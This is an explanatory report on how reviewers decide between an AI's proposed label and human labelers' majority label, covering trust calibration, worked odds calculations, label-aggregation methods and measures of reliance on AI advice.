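# Trust in AI labels and in human labelers' consensus when the two disagree

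## How labels come to conflict, and who decides

Data labeling means attaching a category, score or other judgment to a piece of data, such as "spam" to an email or "refund request" to a customer's message. Machine-learning models learn from labeled examples, and engineers test the finished models on other labeled examples, so much of the field depends on people who read items one by one and pick a label from a list. People make mistakes and disagree, so organizations often ask several of them to label the same item and keep the label that most of them chose. An AI model can also label the item. The model and the majority usually agree, but when they don't, somebody has to decide which to believe. This report examines how people make that decision and whether they weight each source according to how often it is right.

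### From several answers to one label

A labeler is a person who gives an item one of its first labels. The number of labelers per item depends mostly on budget. Amazon Web Services' *Annotation consolidation* describes a service, since closed to new customers, that sends each text to three people by default. Using more people can make the result more accurate, but it costs more. Labelers normally work separately. In the labeling tool that Encord's *Consensus Workflows* describes, for example, they do not see each other's labels. If three labelers copied from one another, their matching labels would reflect only one opinion.

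How often three people agree depends on the task. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents act in risky situations, three labelers judged each item without seeing any model's label. Of the 243 items that ended up with a final label, all three labelers agreed on 165, two outvoted the third on 67, and on 11 they gave three different answers. The label that most of an item's labelers chose is its majority label, also called the labelers' consensus, although one of the three may have disagreed.

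Majority vote appears to be the most common way to combine several labels into one. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets. Among those that had to combine labels, 34 percent reported using a majority vote, 14 percent reported having a skilled person settle items by hand, and 46 percent did not make their method clear. If the vote is tied, a project can discard the item or bring in another labeler. Statistical methods can also estimate how reliable each labeler is and give more weight to the better ones. Amazon's service uses such a method, but Klie and colleagues found them in only two of the publications.

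Majority voting works best when the outvoted labeler made a mistake. This is often the case, because labelers get tired or never understood the instructions. But Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, point out that careful people also disagree, because the task is ambiguous or because they bring different knowledge to it. Even in image labeling, it can be unclear whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". A person from the community that a post insults may understand the post better than the two labelers who outvote her, but majority voting discards her answer as it would a mistake.

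### One message, two topics

An AI label is the label a model proposes for an item. The model may be a classifier trained on earlier labeled messages to pick from a fixed list of topics, or a language model given the message and the list as text.

A dispute over labels can arise when a message seems to fit more than one topic. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020) introduced BANKING77, a dataset of 13,083 messages from a bank's customers in 77 topics, some of which partly overlap. One message, "Money that I have transferred hasn't arrived yet", seems to fit both "balance not updated after bank transfer" and "transfer not received by recipient". The right topic depends on whose account the money was going to, which the customer doesn't say.

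Suppose that two labelers choose "balance not updated" and one chooses "not received by recipient". (Only the votes are made up; the message and the topics are real.) The majority label is then "balance not updated", but the AI label is "not received by recipient". An item whose AI label and majority label differ is a disputed item. It goes to a reviewer, the person who decides the final label after seeing labels from others, from an AI or from both. The reviewer rereads the message and checks the bank's definitions of the two topics. Perhaps she reasons that someone waiting for money in their own account would have mentioned the balance, and picks "not received by recipient". The final label then matches the AI label and the choice of the labeler who was outvoted.

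Another reviewer could easily decide the other way. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (2024) describes a system that kept both topics open for this message and produced a question asking whether the customer or the recipient had not received the money. A reviewer working through last month's messages can't ask the customer. She has to resolve the ambiguity herself, and she may do so based on her opinion of the two sources, such as a belief that the labelers are careless or that the model is bad at banking.

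Some disputes are never decided in favor of one answer. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes checks in which a labeler's answer stood if a language model agreed with it, and a reviewer decided the rest. Of the 183 final labels, 36 were indecisive, meaning that both answers were acceptable, neither was, or nobody could tell.

### Choosing, taking advice and correcting

Few experiments show the same person both an AI label and a majority label during a labeling task. Most of what researchers know comes from studies of people in similar situations, which are easy to confuse with the reviewer's.

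The reviewer sees an AI label and a majority label for the same item and chooses between them before committing to an answer of her own. Only this arrangement addresses the question directly, and Brachman and colleagues (2022) used it with their participants in *Reliance and Automation for Human-AI Collaborative Data Labeling Conflict Resolution*. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) describe a recent case from practice in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*. They had two language models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, label news summaries from two datasets that experts had already labeled as faithful or unfaithful to the article. When the three labels did not all match, two of the researchers looked at the expert label and both models' output and decided on a label. When the models agreed with each other but not with the experts, the researchers sided with the models in 15 of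 21 cases in one dataset and 55 of 63 in the other.

That is a lot of siding with the models, but it's hard to say why. Each model gave a short reason and pointed to the words it had flagged as unsupported, while the expert label came with no reason. Also, only the smaller dataset, with 21 such cases, used majority labels. In the larger one, a summary counted as faithful only if all three experts gave it the top score, so one expert's doubt was enough to keep it from counting as faithful.

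Taking advice is a different situation. A person first gives an answer, then sees what a source recommends, and keeps or changes the answer. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, with the person as the judge. In *When Models Disagree* (2026), a single labeler worked through 40 public comments alone, then saw labels from four language models and could keep the first answer, take one of theirs or write a new one. Because the person already has an answer, their response to the advice is harder to interpret. Someone who ignores the AI may think poorly of it, or may just feel sure of their own answer.

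Advice experiments can still help us understand the reviewer's choice if they vary the source. If one group gets advice from "an AI" and another gets the same advice from "other people", attachment to one's own answer should be about equal in both, so a difference in how far people move reflects the effect of the source. Advice experiments are also common. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which took people through each decision in more than one step. Most of the participants were novices, though, and a professional reviewer might behave differently.

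A person may also correct a suggestion, which means seeing an AI label and accepting or replacing it with no other source in view. Much everyday labeling software works like this. In *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*, Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021) asked 54 crowd workers to sort customer messages to a phone company, such as "Why does my call drop every time I drive to work?", into 21 topics. Some worked unaided. Others saw the five topics that a classifier ranked most probable, with the full list a click away. One version of the classifier ranked the right topic first for 44 percent of messages, and the other did so for 59 percent. People with help were 6 percent more accurate than people without, and which version they had made no significant difference.

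Desmond and colleagues take this as a sign that labelers notice bad suggestions and don't rely on them too much. They may be right, but the weaker classifier's five suggestions included the right topic for 86 percent of messages, against 94 percent for the stronger one, so both groups mostly had a good short list to choose from. And 54 people in three groups is a small sample for detecting a modest difference. Experiments of this type can show how readily people let a wrong AI label pass, but not whether they would prefer the AI to three human labelers, because no human labelers were consulted.

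### Trust, reliance and calibration

Researchers distinguish trust from reliance, though in ordinary speech a reviewer who keeps picking the AI label "trusts the AI". Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a much-used review from 2004, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose by it. A reviewer's trust is her belief or feeling that a source will be right, and it is usually measured by asking her. Reliance is behavior, in this case how often and how far she follows the source, so it is measured from her decisions.

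A person's reliance on an AI can differ from their trust in it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the other causes of reliance. A reviewer with two hundred items left on a Friday afternoon may accept every AI label despite having a low opinion of the AI. Raees and Papangelis note that someone may also trust a system highly because its answers match their own, without having assessed its advice.

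Trust is calibrated when it matches how good the source is. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust. The corresponding errors in behavior are over-reliance, or following a source when it is wrong, and under-reliance, or rejecting it when it is right. Both errors are older than AI labeling. Lee and See's examples include the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until they ran aground, and paper-mill operators who refused to use automated controllers that could have helped them.

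When a reviewer has two sources, she can over-rely on one and under-rely on the other in the same decision. She does this if she picks the AI label when the majority label is right. If both labels are wrong, picking either one is over-reliance, and she should have chosen a third.

It is also not enough to follow a source as often as it is right overall. Suppose the AI and the majority disagree on 100 messages, and the AI is right on 60 of them and the majority on the other 40. A reviewer who believes the AI is right about 60 percent of the time has a calibrated belief. But if she acts on it by following the AI on 60 messages chosen at random and the majority on the other 40, she can expect to get 60 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.4 = 52 right, fewer than the 60 she would get by always following the AI.

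Suppose that 60 of the messages are about transfers, where the AI is right on 50, and 40 are about cards, where the AI is right on only 10 and the labelers are right on 30. Following the AI on transfers and the labelers on cards gets 50 + 30 = 80 right. So calibrated trust has to mean trust or reliance that matches how often the source is right, both overall and on the kinds of item where its accuracy differs. Lee and See call the second part specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function of a system instead of to the system as a whole.

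### Two opposite leanings, and where they end up

Algorithm aversion is the finding that people give an algorithm's advice less weight than a person's, even when it is at least as good. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite finding, that people give the algorithm's advice more weight. Neither term establishes which source deserved more weight. A reviewer who avoids a bad model is well calibrated, even if her behavior is called algorithm aversion.

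A reviewer's bias for or against the AI would affect the final labels, which are then used to train and test other models. A reviewer who trusts the AI too little leaves in labelers' mistakes that it could have caught, and one who trusts it too much replaces correct human labels with the AI's mistakes.

Wrong labels harm both the training and the testing of models. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used a group of language models to look for wrong labels in four text datasets, and estimated that 6 to 21 percent of the labels in their samples were wrong. Dropping or flipping the suspect labels before training improved the resulting models by up to 4 percent. In testing, the language models scored up to 15 percent better once experts had corrected the labels, so much of the models' apparent error was the labelers'. A dataset's creators can also underestimate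 how many of its labels are wrong. The creators of TACRED, a dataset about relations between people and organizations, checked 300 examples and estimated that 6.7 percent were wrong. According to Klie and colleagues, a later team checked the whole dataset and found that 23.9 percent were wrong.

When AI models help decide the labels in test data, their measured accuracy can rise even if the labels have not become more correct. After Atasoy and colleagues put their adjudicated labels into the smaller of their two datasets, GPT-5 Mini's measured accuracy rose by 4.25 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 8.51. The adjudicators may have corrected real errors, or they may have accepted the models' explanations too easily. Either would raise measured accuracy, so the scores can't show which happened. Telling the two apart requires gold labels, which are labels treated as correct for checking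 others, from someone the models could not have influenced. Nahum and colleagues obtained such labels by having their experts judge each disputed item without seeing either the original label or the models' labels.

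## Working out which source is more likely right on a disputed item

A reviewer who sides with the AI on seven out of ten disputed items may be trusting it too much, too little or about the right amount, depending on how often the AI is right on those items. The AI's overall accuracy is a poor guide to this, because it is based mostly on items where the AI and the labelers agreed, and those never reach a reviewer.

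### A worked example

Suppose there are two possible labels, equally common. Each of three labelers is right on 80 percent of messages, and the AI is right on 90 percent. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one source doesn't change the chance that another is wrong on the same message. All three labelers are then right on 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2 percent of messages, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4 percent. The majority label is therefore right on 89.6 percent of messages, almost as often as the AI.

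Out of 10,000 messages, the AI label and the majority label will differ on 1,832. The AI is right on 936 of these (10,000 × 0.9 × 0.104) and the majority on 896 (10,000 × 0.1 × 0.896). So an AI that is 90 percent accurate overall is right on only 51 percent of disputed items, and a reviewer who knows only that the two sources differ has little reason to favor either one.

She usually knows more than that, because she can see how the labelers voted.

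| Labelers' vote | Disputed items | AI right | Majority right | AI's chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 1,248 | 864 | 384 | 69% |
| Unanimous | 584 | 72 | 512 | 12% |
| All disputed items | 1,832 | 936 | 896 | 51% |

A labeler who is right 80 percent of the time has odds of 4 to 1, and an AI that is right 90 percent of the time has odds of 9 to 1. If errors are independent, the odds of sources that agree multiply, and equally accurate sources that disagree cancel out. When two of three labelers disagree with the AI and the third agrees with it, the third cancels out one of the two. That leaves one labeler at 4 to 1 against the AI at 9 to 1, so the AI is right 9 times in 13. When all three labelers disagree with the AI, their combined odds are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, and the AI is right only 9 times in 73.

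The best policy in this example is to follow the AI on split votes and the labelers on unanimous ones. It gets 864 + 512 = 1,376 disputed items right, or 75 percent.

If both sources label the same items, the one with the higher overall accuracy must be right on more of the disputed items, since the two score the same wherever they agree. But the reviewer can't tell from overall accuracy alone how many more it gets right, or which ones.

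The example also favors the AI by assuming that messages that divide the labelers are no harder for the AI than the rest. Suppose its accuracy falls to 70 percent on split items. Its odds of being right there are 7 to 3, worse than a single labeler's 4 to 1, and its chance of being right on a disputed split item drops from 69 percent to 37 percent, so the reviewer should side with the majority. The reviewer should side with the AI on split items only if it is right on more than 80 percent of them, and against a unanimous vote only if it is right on more than about 98.5 percent of such items. Someone who measured 90 percent accuracy by testing the AI mainly on easy messages would not know that its accuracy drops on split items.

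When there are more than two possible labels, both sources can be wrong. Agreement among labelers is usually stronger evidence than it would be with only two labels, because two people who make mistakes are unlikely to choose the same wrong topic out of 77. The exception is when everyone is likely to choose the same wrong topic, such as one of the two overlapping transfer topics in the bank's list.

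### What experts found when they rechecked disputed labels

In real disputes, the odds that each source is right aren't known in advance, but Nahum and colleagues report enough numbers in the EMNLP 2025 version of their study to calculate how often the AI was right. The experts were rechecking a dataset, so the study doesn't show how reviewers choose between the two sources.

Each item in their four datasets pairs a source text with a second text, and the label records whether the second is factually consistent with the first. In one dataset, for example, "She is the nominee in 2016" was labeled inconsistent with a passage that describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The researchers drew 160 items from each dataset and labeled them with GPT-4 and PaLM2, using four differently worded prompts for each. They averaged the resulting probabilities and took the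 more probable label as the AI label. Two of the authors served as the experts who judged the disputed items. They worked separately at first, then discussed the items they disagreed on.

| Dataset | Kind of text | AI and original label differed | Original label wrong | AI right on disputed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | News summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
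| VitaminC | Claims to verify | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The last column is the error rate divided by the rate of disagreement. Across all 640 items, the AI was right on about 84 of 182 disputed items, or 46 percent. (These counts are approximate. The paper also reports that the experts labeled 222 items, more than the disagreement rates imply.) If every label on which the two sources agreed was correct, their overall accuracy was nearly the same, about 87 percent for the original labels and 85 percent for the AI. But the AI was right in well over half of the disputes about dialogue and little more than a quarter of those about paraphrases. A reviewer who used the pooled figure for both would trust the AI too little on dialogue and too much on paraphrases.

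MNBM and BEGIN are closest to an ordinary labeling project, because both used the majority vote of three trained labelers. In VitaminC, most labels came from the people who wrote the claims, who intended each one to be true or false.

The experts never rechecked items on which the AI and the original label agreed, so any mistake the two shared still counts as correct, and the true error rates may be higher. The disputed items were also hard for the experts, who gave the same answer on 75.7 percent of them before discussion and 93.2 percent after. GPT-4 and PaLM2 date from 2023, so experts would side with current models on a different share of disputed items.

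The AI's confidence helped predict which label was right in a dispute. When the averaged probability of the AI's label was above 95 percent, the original label was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. At lower confidence, the experts sided with the AI less often. A reviewer who has these confidence figures could use them much as she uses the vote, if someone has checked them on the same kind of item.

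### Shared mistakes

The worked example assumed that labelers make errors independently, but they often don't. If they did, two people who are each 80 percent accurate on a two-label task would both pick the wrong label on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of items. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that hard items raise this figure. One of them had worked on a project to mark names in text, where labelers tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names.

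A few such items can change a reviewer's odds a great deal. Suppose that 5 percent of messages mislead all three labelers, while each labeler is still right on 80 percent overall. If those messages don't trouble the AI more than others do, its chance of being right against a unanimous vote rises from 12 percent to 46 percent. If they mislead the AI too, all four sources agree on the wrong label and the message never reaches the reviewer. The bank customer's message about a missing transfer left every reader with the same gap to fill. (Some items like this have no single right label, which raises separate problems.)

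Carelessness can also produce agreement. Nahum and colleagues paid crowd workers to label 400 of their items, with three workers on each. Among the items that all three workers called consistent, 37.9 percent were inconsistent according to both the original label and the gold label. In the worked example, a unanimous vote is wrong only 1.5 percent of the time. This is an extreme case, because the workers needed few qualifications and the researchers rejected almost half of their work. But finding an inconsistency takes close reading, so people who skim will tend to agree on "consistent".

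Labelers may also have used an AI. Nahum and colleagues turned off copying and right-clicking in their labeling page because earlier research had found crowd workers using language models to do their tasks. Suppose two of the three labelers paste each message into the same chatbot, which is right 80 percent of the time. Their votes always match, so the majority label is the chatbot's label, and its accuracy is 80 percent instead of 89.6 percent. A different AI with 90 percent accuracy and independent errors would then be right on 90 percent of disputed split items instead of 69 percent, and on 36 percent of disputed unanimous ones instead of 12 percent. The reviewer would see the same votes whether or not the labelers had used the chatbot. If the chatbot is also the source of the AI label, there will be few disputes to review, and the labels will mostly come from one model.

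### Models with their own definitions

An AI's mistakes also tend to cluster on particular kinds of item. One reason, for a language model, is that it has already learned a meaning for a category before anyone gives it instructions. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested this on toxic language, which different datasets define differently. Their plain-language summary, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), gives the example of "you are awful at this". A game company might call this toxic because it insults another player, while a hate-speech policy would allow it because it doesn't target a protected group.

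The researchers had nine language models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, label 1,000 items from each of five datasets. They also asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how close the explanation was to each dataset's definition. After they added a sixth dataset and adjusted for some datasets being harder than others, models with closer explanations tended to label more accurately, with a moderate correlation of 0.41.

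Better instructions left most of the models' mistakes uncorrected. The models first labeled each item with only the category's name as guidance. Adding the dataset's definition, some worked examples or an automatically improved prompt then corrected 34.8 percent of the wrong labels, but only 20.8 percent of those given with more than 90 percent confidence.

A model that applies the wrong definition will repeatedly disagree with human labelers about the same kind of message, and will usually be wrong. For example, if a model counts all rudeness as toxic but the policy covers only attacks on protected groups, most of its disagreements with labelers about rude messages will be mistakes, even if it is accurate on other messages.

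The model's stated confidence won't reveal whether the definition it was given has skewed its labels. When Casanova and colleagues gave the models definitions borrowed from other datasets, the labels shifted as the wording would suggest. The models applied the label too rarely, by 7 to 12 percentage points, with the narrowest definitions and too often, by 13 points, with the broadest one. Their average confidence stayed between 85 and 91 percent across all the definitions.

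That seems to conflict with the finding that experts sided with confident models more often. Nahum and colleagues measured confidence by averaging the probabilities the models assigned to each label, while Casanova and colleagues asked the models to state a number. But both results could hold even with the same measure, because confidence can separate clear items from unclear ones under a given definition without showing that the definition is wrong.

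Casanova and colleagues counted a model's label as wrong whenever it differed from the dataset's label, but the rechecks by Nahum and colleagues show how often labels like these can be wrong. So some of the stubborn "mistakes" may have been correct. One borrowed definition produced slightly higher accuracy than the datasets' own definitions, 82.6 percent against 82.0, perhaps because the labelers hadn't followed the official wording closely. The nine models are also older than the best current ones, which may follow definitions better.

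### Estimating reliability without gold labels

So far every calculation has needed to know how accurate each source is, and that normally takes gold labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate it without them. They were working on patient records, where several doctors may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. The idea is that a source that often disagrees with the others is probably less reliable, so its answers should get less weight. The method runs as follows:

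1. Give each item a provisional answer, usually the majority label.
2. Compare each source with the provisional answers and count how often it gives each label when the provisional answer is "toxic", when it is "not toxic" and so on. Also count how common each answer is.
3. Use those counts to work out, for each item, how probable each possible answer is given all the labels it received. These probabilities replace the provisional answers.
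4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers barely change, then give each item its most probable label.

Suppose two labels are equally common, and labelers A, B and C match the provisional answers 95, 80 and 60 percent of the time. Their odds of matching are 19 to 1, 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. When B and C outvote A, their combined odds are 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1, which is less than A's 19 to 1, so step 3 favors A's answer. In the next round, A matches the provisional answers more often, and B and C match them less often.

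This example uses one accuracy figure per labeler, as does the simplest version of the method, for which *Convergence Behavior of an Adversarial Weak Supervision Method* (2024) gives the procedure. The full version keeps a separate error rate for each true label, which can overturn a vote even more sharply. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, label 1 is right for 20 percent of items and label 2 for the other 80. Two labelers choose label 1 and a third chooses label 2. But the first two have a habit of choosing label 1 when label 2 is right, on 40 and 30 percent of such items, while the third rarely misses a true label 1. The calculation is:

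- Label 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- Label 2: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

The first number is 11 percent of the total, so the majority label has only an 11 percent chance of being right.

The same calculation can include the AI as a fourth source. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends treating each language model as a labeler, and notes that the Dawid-Skene method doesn't account for item difficulty. A related method, GLAD, estimates difficulty but assumes that a source makes each kind of mistake equally often.

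Another approach combines a classifier's probabilities with the labelers' votes. In Cleanlab's *Estimate Consensus and Annotator Quality for Data Labeled by Multiple Annotators*, a tutorial for the company's own software, this raised the accuracy of the final labels from 85.8 percent under majority vote to 98.0 percent. However, a program generated both the items, around 300 of them, and the answers of 50 simulated labelers, whose errors were independent by design. Human labelers' errors are unlikely to be independent.

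All these methods can go wrong when sources share mistakes. Without gold labels, they rely mostly on agreement, so if three labelers are misled by the same message and the AI isn't, the Dawid-Skene method will tend to lower its estimate of the AI's accuracy. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs an example with three language models, two of which share much of their training data and their prompts. Even with the correct accuracy for each model, a calculation that assumes independence gives the opposite label from one that accounts for the overlap.

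The same problem shows up with real models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tried several ways of combining language models' answers on four tests. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the Dawid-Skene method scored 70.7 percent, worse than a plain majority vote. Choosing models from different families barely made their errors more independent. The panels had no human labelers, so the result doesn't show how badly the method would do on three people and an AI. But it suggests that when two language models agree against the labelers, a reviewer should count their agreement as much less than two separate votes.

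### Knowing where each source is better

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies mathematically what it takes to get the best results from a person and a model. In the statistical sense used there, a source is calibrated on a group of items if the probability it gives each label matches how often that label is right in that group. Smaller groups are a stricter test. The paper contains proofs, simulations and an analysis of existing labels, with image classifiers as the AI. It doesn't test how reviewers behave, and it mostly concerns a single person's answer rather than a majority label.

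One way to combine the two sources is to multiply the model's probability for each label by the chance that the person would have given their answer if that label were right. This is the same arithmetic as the odds above, and it also assumes independent errors. If the person and the model base their answers on the same picture, the calculation counts the same evidence twice. Researchers tested this on 28,997 image classifications by 145 people, combined with the output of a classifier whose confidence they could adjust. The version with the best-calibrated confidence never gave the best combined result. In a simulation with skin lesions, the classifier had only the image, and a simulated person had only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. There the best-calibrated classifier did give the best combined result, as the theory predicts for sources with separate information.

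The other way is to pick one source for each item, which is closer to the reviewer's job. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that whoever picks can do as well as possible only if they can tell which items the person is better on and which the model is better on. In their proof, a program picks before seeing the person's answer. A human reviewer has more information, since she sees the labels and can read the message herself, but she still has to make the same distinction.

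Even that may not be enough if one source has information that the reviewer choosing between them lacks. If the labelers could open the customer's account and the reviewer can't, some of their odd-looking labels will be based on what they saw there, and she can't tell which ones.

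## Measuring how far people follow each source

Once an evaluator knows how often each source is right on disputed items, she can check whether a reviewer's decisions reflect those rates. She needs gold labels for a sample of the items and a record of what the reviewer saw and chose. She also needs a suitable measure, because the most obvious one, how often the reviewer and the AI give the same label, can be badly misleading.

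### Agreement and reliance

Raees and Papangelis call that measure the agreement fraction, and 8 of the 22 studies in their review used it. A reviewer can score high on it without ever following the AI. In the earlier example with three labelers and an AI, the AI label matched the majority label on 8,168 of 10,000 messages. A reviewer who decided every dispute in the labelers' favor would still agree with the AI on 82 percent of them.

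The evaluator should therefore leave out the undisputed items. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from the human one. In a review, that is the share of disputed items on which the reviewer sides with the AI, or her follow rate. (Guo and colleagues had the person's own earlier prediction in mind as the human recommendation, but the definition works for a majority label too.)

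A follow rate can still overstate reliance, because a reviewer who ignores both labels and reads each message herself will sometimes arrive at the AI's answer. One remedy is to ask for her answer before she sees any labels. The evaluator can then calculate the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on AI advice, defines as the number of answers a person switched to match the AI, divided by the number on which her first answer and the AI's differed.

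Asking reviewers for a first answer changes the task, though, because it gives them something to defend. Alternatively, a second group of reviewers can decide the same disputed items without seeing either label. If this group chooses the AI's answer on 50 percent of items, and reviewers who see both labels choose it on 65 percent, seeing the labels accounts for about 15 percentage points. This comparison works only for groups and can't show how much any one reviewer relied on the AI.

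### How far an answer moves

With a first answer on record, the evaluator can also measure the size of a change. Suppose a reviewer rates how likely it is that a message is a refund request, from 0 to 100. Her first answer is 40, the AI's is 80, and after seeing it she moves to 60. The weight of advice is the share of the distance that she moved:

weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer) = (60 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40) = 0.5

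A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, 1 means that they adopted it, and a negative weight means that they moved away from it. The formula is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and unstable when the two are close. For example, someone who moves from 78 to 88 after advice of 80 gets a weight of 5. Researchers usually cap the weight at 1, but Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, capped it at 5. Their participants answered on a slider between two labels, and the researchers wanted to capture people who ended up more confident in a label than the advice indicated.

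Different behavior can produce the same average weight. If ten reviewers average 0.5, each may have moved halfway toward the advice, or five may have adopted it while five ignored it. The activation rate, the share of answers that a person changes at all, is 100 percent in the first case and 50 percent in the second. Vodrahalli and colleagues counted a change only if it covered at least 3.5 percent of the slider, the width of its knob. In their study, the source's name affected how often participants changed an answer, but not how far they moved when they did.

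Activation has a ceiling because a person who has already put the slider within 3.5 percent of one end can't move it far enough to count when the advice agrees with her. An evaluator who pools agreeing and disagreeing advice will therefore conclude that very confident people ignore advice, even though some of them had no room to respond.

When the reviewer picks a topic from a list, her weight of advice is 0 if she keeps her first label and 1 if she switches to the AI's, so the average weight equals the switch fraction. A switch to a third label fits neither case and needs its own count. Weight of advice is mostly useful where reviewers give a score or a level of confidence, because they can then move part of the way toward the AI's answer.

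The right weight depends on how good the advice is. If the reviewer and the AI are equally accurate and make independent errors, she will usually do best by averaging their answers, a weight of 0.5. If the advice is the average of three labelers who are each as good as she is, she should average all four people's answers, a weight of 0.75. A reviewer who weights both sources at 0.5 is therefore giving the AI the right weight but the labelers too little.

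### Whether the answer should have moved

The next measures need gold labels. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, define two error rates for people who check suggested labels:

- Overcorrection is the number of correct labels that the person rejected, divided by all the correct labels she saw.
- Undercorrection is the number of wrong labels that she accepted, divided by all the wrong labels she saw.

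Overcorrection is a form of under-reliance and undercorrection is a form of over-reliance, so the terms are easy to mix up.

An evaluator needs both rates, since a change that improves one can worsen the other. In the advice experiment in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples switched from a wrong first answer to correct AI advice more often than people whose explanations only pointed to features of the case. But they were worse at keeping a correct first answer when the AI was wrong than people who saw no explanation. Both effects could have been anywhere from tiny to large (0.3 to 32.9 percent for the first and 1.0 to 24.6 percent for the second).

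A single overall score doesn't separate following correct advice from overriding wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), another advice experiment, scored people on how often they did either. Explanations raised the score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. People got no better at catching mistakes, so the gain must have come from following correct advice more often.

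Low overcorrection and undercorrection rates don't prove that a person used the AI. For example, a person might ignore the AI label and pick the right one of two labels 80 percent of the time. When the AI label is correct, her label will differ from it 20 percent of the time, which is her overcorrection rate. When the AI label is wrong, her label will match it 20 percent of the time, which is her undercorrection rate.

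For this reason, about half of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used measures that depend on the person's first answer. Relative AI reliance is the share of items on which she switched to the AI's answer, out of those where she started out wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share on which she kept her own answer, out of those where she started out right and the AI was wrong. The person who ignores the AI would score 0 percent on the first and 100 percent on the second, which describes her much better.

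### Two reviewers

Matching rates can also mislead. Suppose an evaluator has gold labels for 100 disputed items. The AI is right on 60 and the labelers are right on the other 40. Two reviewers decide all 100, and the table compares them with a policy of always picking the AI label.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Always the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with the AI where it is right (60 items) | 42 | 36 | 60 |
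| Sides with the AI where it is wrong (40 items) | 12 | 24 | 40 |
| Follow rate | 54% | 60% | 100% |
| Overcorrection of the AI label | 30% | 40% | 0% |
| Undercorrection of the AI label | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Final labels right | 70 | 52 | 60 |

Reviewer B sides with the AI 60 percent of the time whether it is right or wrong, so her choices are unrelated to its accuracy. She looks perfectly calibrated if we compare only her follow rate with the AI's accuracy, because the AI is also right 60 percent of the time. She gets 52 items right, which is what she could expect from following the AI on a random 60 percent of items, and fewer than the 60 she would get by always following it. Reviewer A's follow rate is further from 60 percent, but she gets 70 right because she can partly tell when the AI is wrong.

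A hundred items is a small sample for judging Reviewer A, however. She overruled the AI on 46 items and was right on 28 of them. A reviewer with a 50 percent chance of being right on each of those items would get at least 28 right about 9 percent of the time, so her lead over always picking the AI could be luck.

Guo and colleagues split a reviewer's shortfall into two parts. They calculate the best score anyone could expect with the information available, then the best score for someone who has to follow the AI exactly as often as this reviewer does. The difference between these two scores, which they call reliance loss, comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Any further drop to the reviewer's actual score, which they call discrimination loss, comes from following the AI on the wrong items.

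Suppose the 100 items are the bank messages from the earlier example, where the AI is right on 50 of the 60 about transfers and 10 of the 40 about cards, and following it only on transfers gets 80 right. Reviewer B follows the AI on 60 items, the same number as this plan, so her whole shortfall of 28 comes from choosing the wrong items. Reviewer A follows it on 54. The best plan at that rate is to follow the AI on 54 of the transfer messages and the labelers on everything else, which gets 45 + 1 + 30 = 76 right on average. Reviewer A therefore loses 4 items through her follow rate and 6 through her choice of items. Telling Reviewer B the AI's overall accuracy would not help her, since her follow rate already matches it.

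*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) uses a simpler measure, the total reward a person or team loses by not always making the best choice. If each correct label earns one point, Reviewer A loses 30 points and Reviewer B loses 48. The measure is useful when some mistakes are more serious than others, because the evaluator can set the points accordingly. But it also counts unavoidable mistakes, so even a reviewer who used the topics perfectly would lose 20 points.

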